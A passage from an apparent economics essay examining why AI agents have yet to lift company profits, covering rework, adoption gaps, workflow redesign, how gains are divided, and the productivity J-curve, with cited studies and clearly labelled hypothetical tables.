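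AI-written changes may also contain hidden faults, but the case that they burden reviewers rests more on their volume than on their quality. Security analyses that Lobentanzer cites flagged problems in 33% of the Python snippets and 25% of the JavaScript snippets that Copilot generated, but these figures come from early tools, and human programmers write insecure code too. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, code from five newer agents contained fewer patterns that suggest a security weakness than comparable human code.

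Sometimes a worker who saves time on a task has to do more work later. Lobentanzer describes a study of 99 healthcare providers who used DAX, Microsoft's AI scribe. Their documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, which would look like a gain to a clinic that measured only the working day, but the time they spent on records after hours rose significantly.

Rework should shrink as models improve, and managers can deal with much of it now by making senders responsible for what they send. But a company can tell whether rework is shrinking only if it tracks the full cost per accepted task, including colleagues' hours.

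### Few users and old routines

An agent can produce savings only on the work people give it. Companies often track the share of staff who have tried a tool, but that share can rise much faster than the share of work the tool does. In a study of an AI scribe called Abridge, also in Lobentanzer's review, the share of physicians using it rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, but the share of notes it wrote rose only from 5% to 15%. A hospital that based its forecast on the share of physicians using the scribe would have expected more than three times the savings it got.

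Employers appear to have a good deal of influence over how much workers use chatbots. In Danish workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, provide them or train staff to use them, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, but only 28% used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard treat these comparisons as descriptive, since an employer may encourage chatbots because its staff already like them.

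Many consultants and executives argue that companies have to redesign work around AI, not just get people to use it. The precedent they cite most often is electricity, which, as Peck notes, took decades to transform factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, many factory owners at first used electric motors to drive the same shafts and belts that steam engines had driven, so the layout of the factory stayed the same. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

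If an agent prepares a loan application in ten minutes instead of two days, but the credit committee still meets only on Thursdays, the customer waits until Thursday. The bottleneck formula applies here too, but the slow stage is a rule that managers can change. The bank would gain more by letting staff approve small loans as they come in.

Estrada reports that nearly three-quarters of the high performers in McKinsey's survey, the 6% that attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI, had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, up from 55% a year earlier. This seems to support redesign, but a survey of this kind can't show that redesign increases profit, because a company whose agents already make money has both the funds and the confidence to reorganise around them.

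If the results of redesigning work vary widely, redesign could lose money on average and still be common among the most successful companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half redesign their work.

| | Companies | Large gain | Average result per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned | 500 | 50 gain $5 million, the other 450 lose $1 million | −$0.4 million |
| Did not redesign | 500 | 15 gain $5 million, the other 485 break even | +$0.15 million |

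Of the 65 companies with a large gain, 50 (77%) had redesigned their work, which is close to McKinsey's figure. A consultant could accurately say that most companies with large gains had redesigned their work, even though a company that did the same would lose $400,000 on average. These numbers are invented, and redesign may well be profitable in reality. To find out, researchers would have to follow companies from the start of a redesign and include those that give up.

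The people who recommend redesign often sell redesign services. Rob Hornby, who helps lead the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that almost every company in the world needs a substantive transformation, and that his firm was seeing an influx of business as a result. He also gave a reason for holding back that has little to do with habit, which is that some banks fear having to cover the loss if an agent spends a customer's money on unwanted purchases. For such a bank, it may be sensible to keep the old process until someone settles who is liable.

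### Gains that go to customers and vendors

A company can remove every bottleneck and use all the time it saves, yet increase its profit only slightly, because others take a share of the gain. Suppose a bookkeeping firm charges $100 for a set of accounts that costs it $90 to prepare, and an agent then saves $20 of labour on each set.

| Who receives part of the $20 | How | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The firm cuts its price to match its rivals | $12 |
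| AI vendor | Fee for each set of accounts | $6 |
| Staff | Higher pay | $1 |
| Owners | Higher profit | $1 |

The agent creates $20 of value, and profit rises from $10 to $11. An economist assessing whether the agent was useful would count all $20, while an investor in the bookkeeping firm would count only the $1 increase in profit.

How customers, the vendor and the firm split the gain depends mostly on who has alternatives. Customers get more when many firms offer the same service and can all buy the same agent. The vendor gets more when its agent is much better than the next one, because it can then charge almost as much as the agent saves. If several vendors sell agents of similar quality, competition pushes their fees down towards the cost of running the model. The firm keeps more if it has something its rivals can't buy, such as twenty years of records of errors in a particular industry's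 accounts.

Experiments inside one company usually can't detect the share of the gains that goes to customers, because rivals haven't had time to respond. In Fang and colleagues' study, a shopping platform sold more when its chatbot answered questions before a purchase. Some of those sales may have come from other shops, and the platform could lose much of the extra revenue once those shops have chatbots too.

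There is little evidence on how these gains are divided. The Danish estimate that only 3–7% of productivity gains reached earnings suggests that workers' share was small, at least for chatbots in 2023 and 2024. Slok reported widening margins at the seven big technology companies, as we'd expect if vendors were taking a large share. But those companies also sell advertising, phones and cloud storage, so their margins are a poor measure of what they earn from AI.

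Profit also stays flat when an agent does nothing, so a firm may wrongly blame competition. Prices and costs can distinguish the two cases. If competition is taking the gain, the firm's cost per set of accounts should have fallen by about as much as the drop in its price plus any rise in its profit margin, and customers should be paying less or getting more. If neither costs nor prices have moved, the agent probably produced no gain. Timing also helps, because the first firms to use a good agent should earn extra profit until their rivals catch up.

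### Delay, or failure?

The most hopeful explanation is that the profits will come later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) sets out a version of it. A new general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, needs a lot of supporting investment in training, new procedures and reorganisation. Statisticians and accountants mostly don't count what this investment creates as an asset. While people are doing this work, they produce less measured output, so measured productivity falls or grows too slowly. Later the new methods raise output, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity because nobody counted the methods among the inputs. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

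Suppose a company with 100 staff sells $10 million of services a year. Its staff spend 10% of their time on training and redesign in the first year and 5% in the second. The new methods make ordinary work 4% more productive in the second year and 12% more productive in the third.

| Year | Sales | Change from the start | Value of time spent on redesign | Sales plus redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
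| Start | $10.00 million | | $0 | $10.00 million |
| 1 | $9.00 million | −10% | $1.00 million | $10.00 million |
| 2 | $9.88 million | −1.2% | $0.52 million | $10.40 million |
| 3 | $11.20 million | +12% | $0 | $11.20 million |

After two years the company has lost $1.12 million in sales, with no offsetting gain in its accounts. In the third year it gains $1.2 million and makes up the loss. A study that ended after the second year would report that the technology had failed.

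Decent evidence suggests that something like this happened with computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that, after counting the hidden investment that went with hardware and software, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. The evidence for AI is more tentative. Humlum and Vestergaard found signs of a trough in Denmark, where employers were paying for training, integration and oversight that had not yet shown up in earnings or hours. They also found that chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and that the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. These moves were too rare to raise average earnings, but could matter more if they become common. People often change occupation for better pay, though, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

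Managers can use the J-curve to excuse almost any poor result. In the example, first-year sales would be the same $9 million even if the redesign were never going to work, so a manager with a failing project can always say that results are about to improve.

One way to test whether profits are only delayed is to check whether the company has made hidden investments, such as time spent on training and reorganisation. A company that has bought licences but done little of either has no temporary dip in profit from such investment to wait out. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025. Unless its staff also spent many unrecorded hours on new methods, this kind of delay can't explain much about its profits.

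A company can also compare departments by how long they have used the agent. If delay is the explanation, departments that started two years ago should be well ahead of those that started six months ago. If they are about equal, waiting longer probably won't help. The comparison is imperfect because the first departments were often the most eager and began with worse models. In the Danish data up to mid-2024, the difference in earnings between users and non-users showed no sign of growing, which is slight evidence against delay. But a year and a half is short compared with the decades that electricity took.

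The most practical test is to separate hours of ordinary work from hours invested in training and redesign. In the example, total sales are still below their starting level in the second year, but sales per hour of ordinary work are up 4%. If the redesign had failed, that figure would be flat. A company that records training and redesign hours from the start could therefore spot the difference a year before it showed up in total sales, provided it decided in advance how large an improvement would justify continuing.
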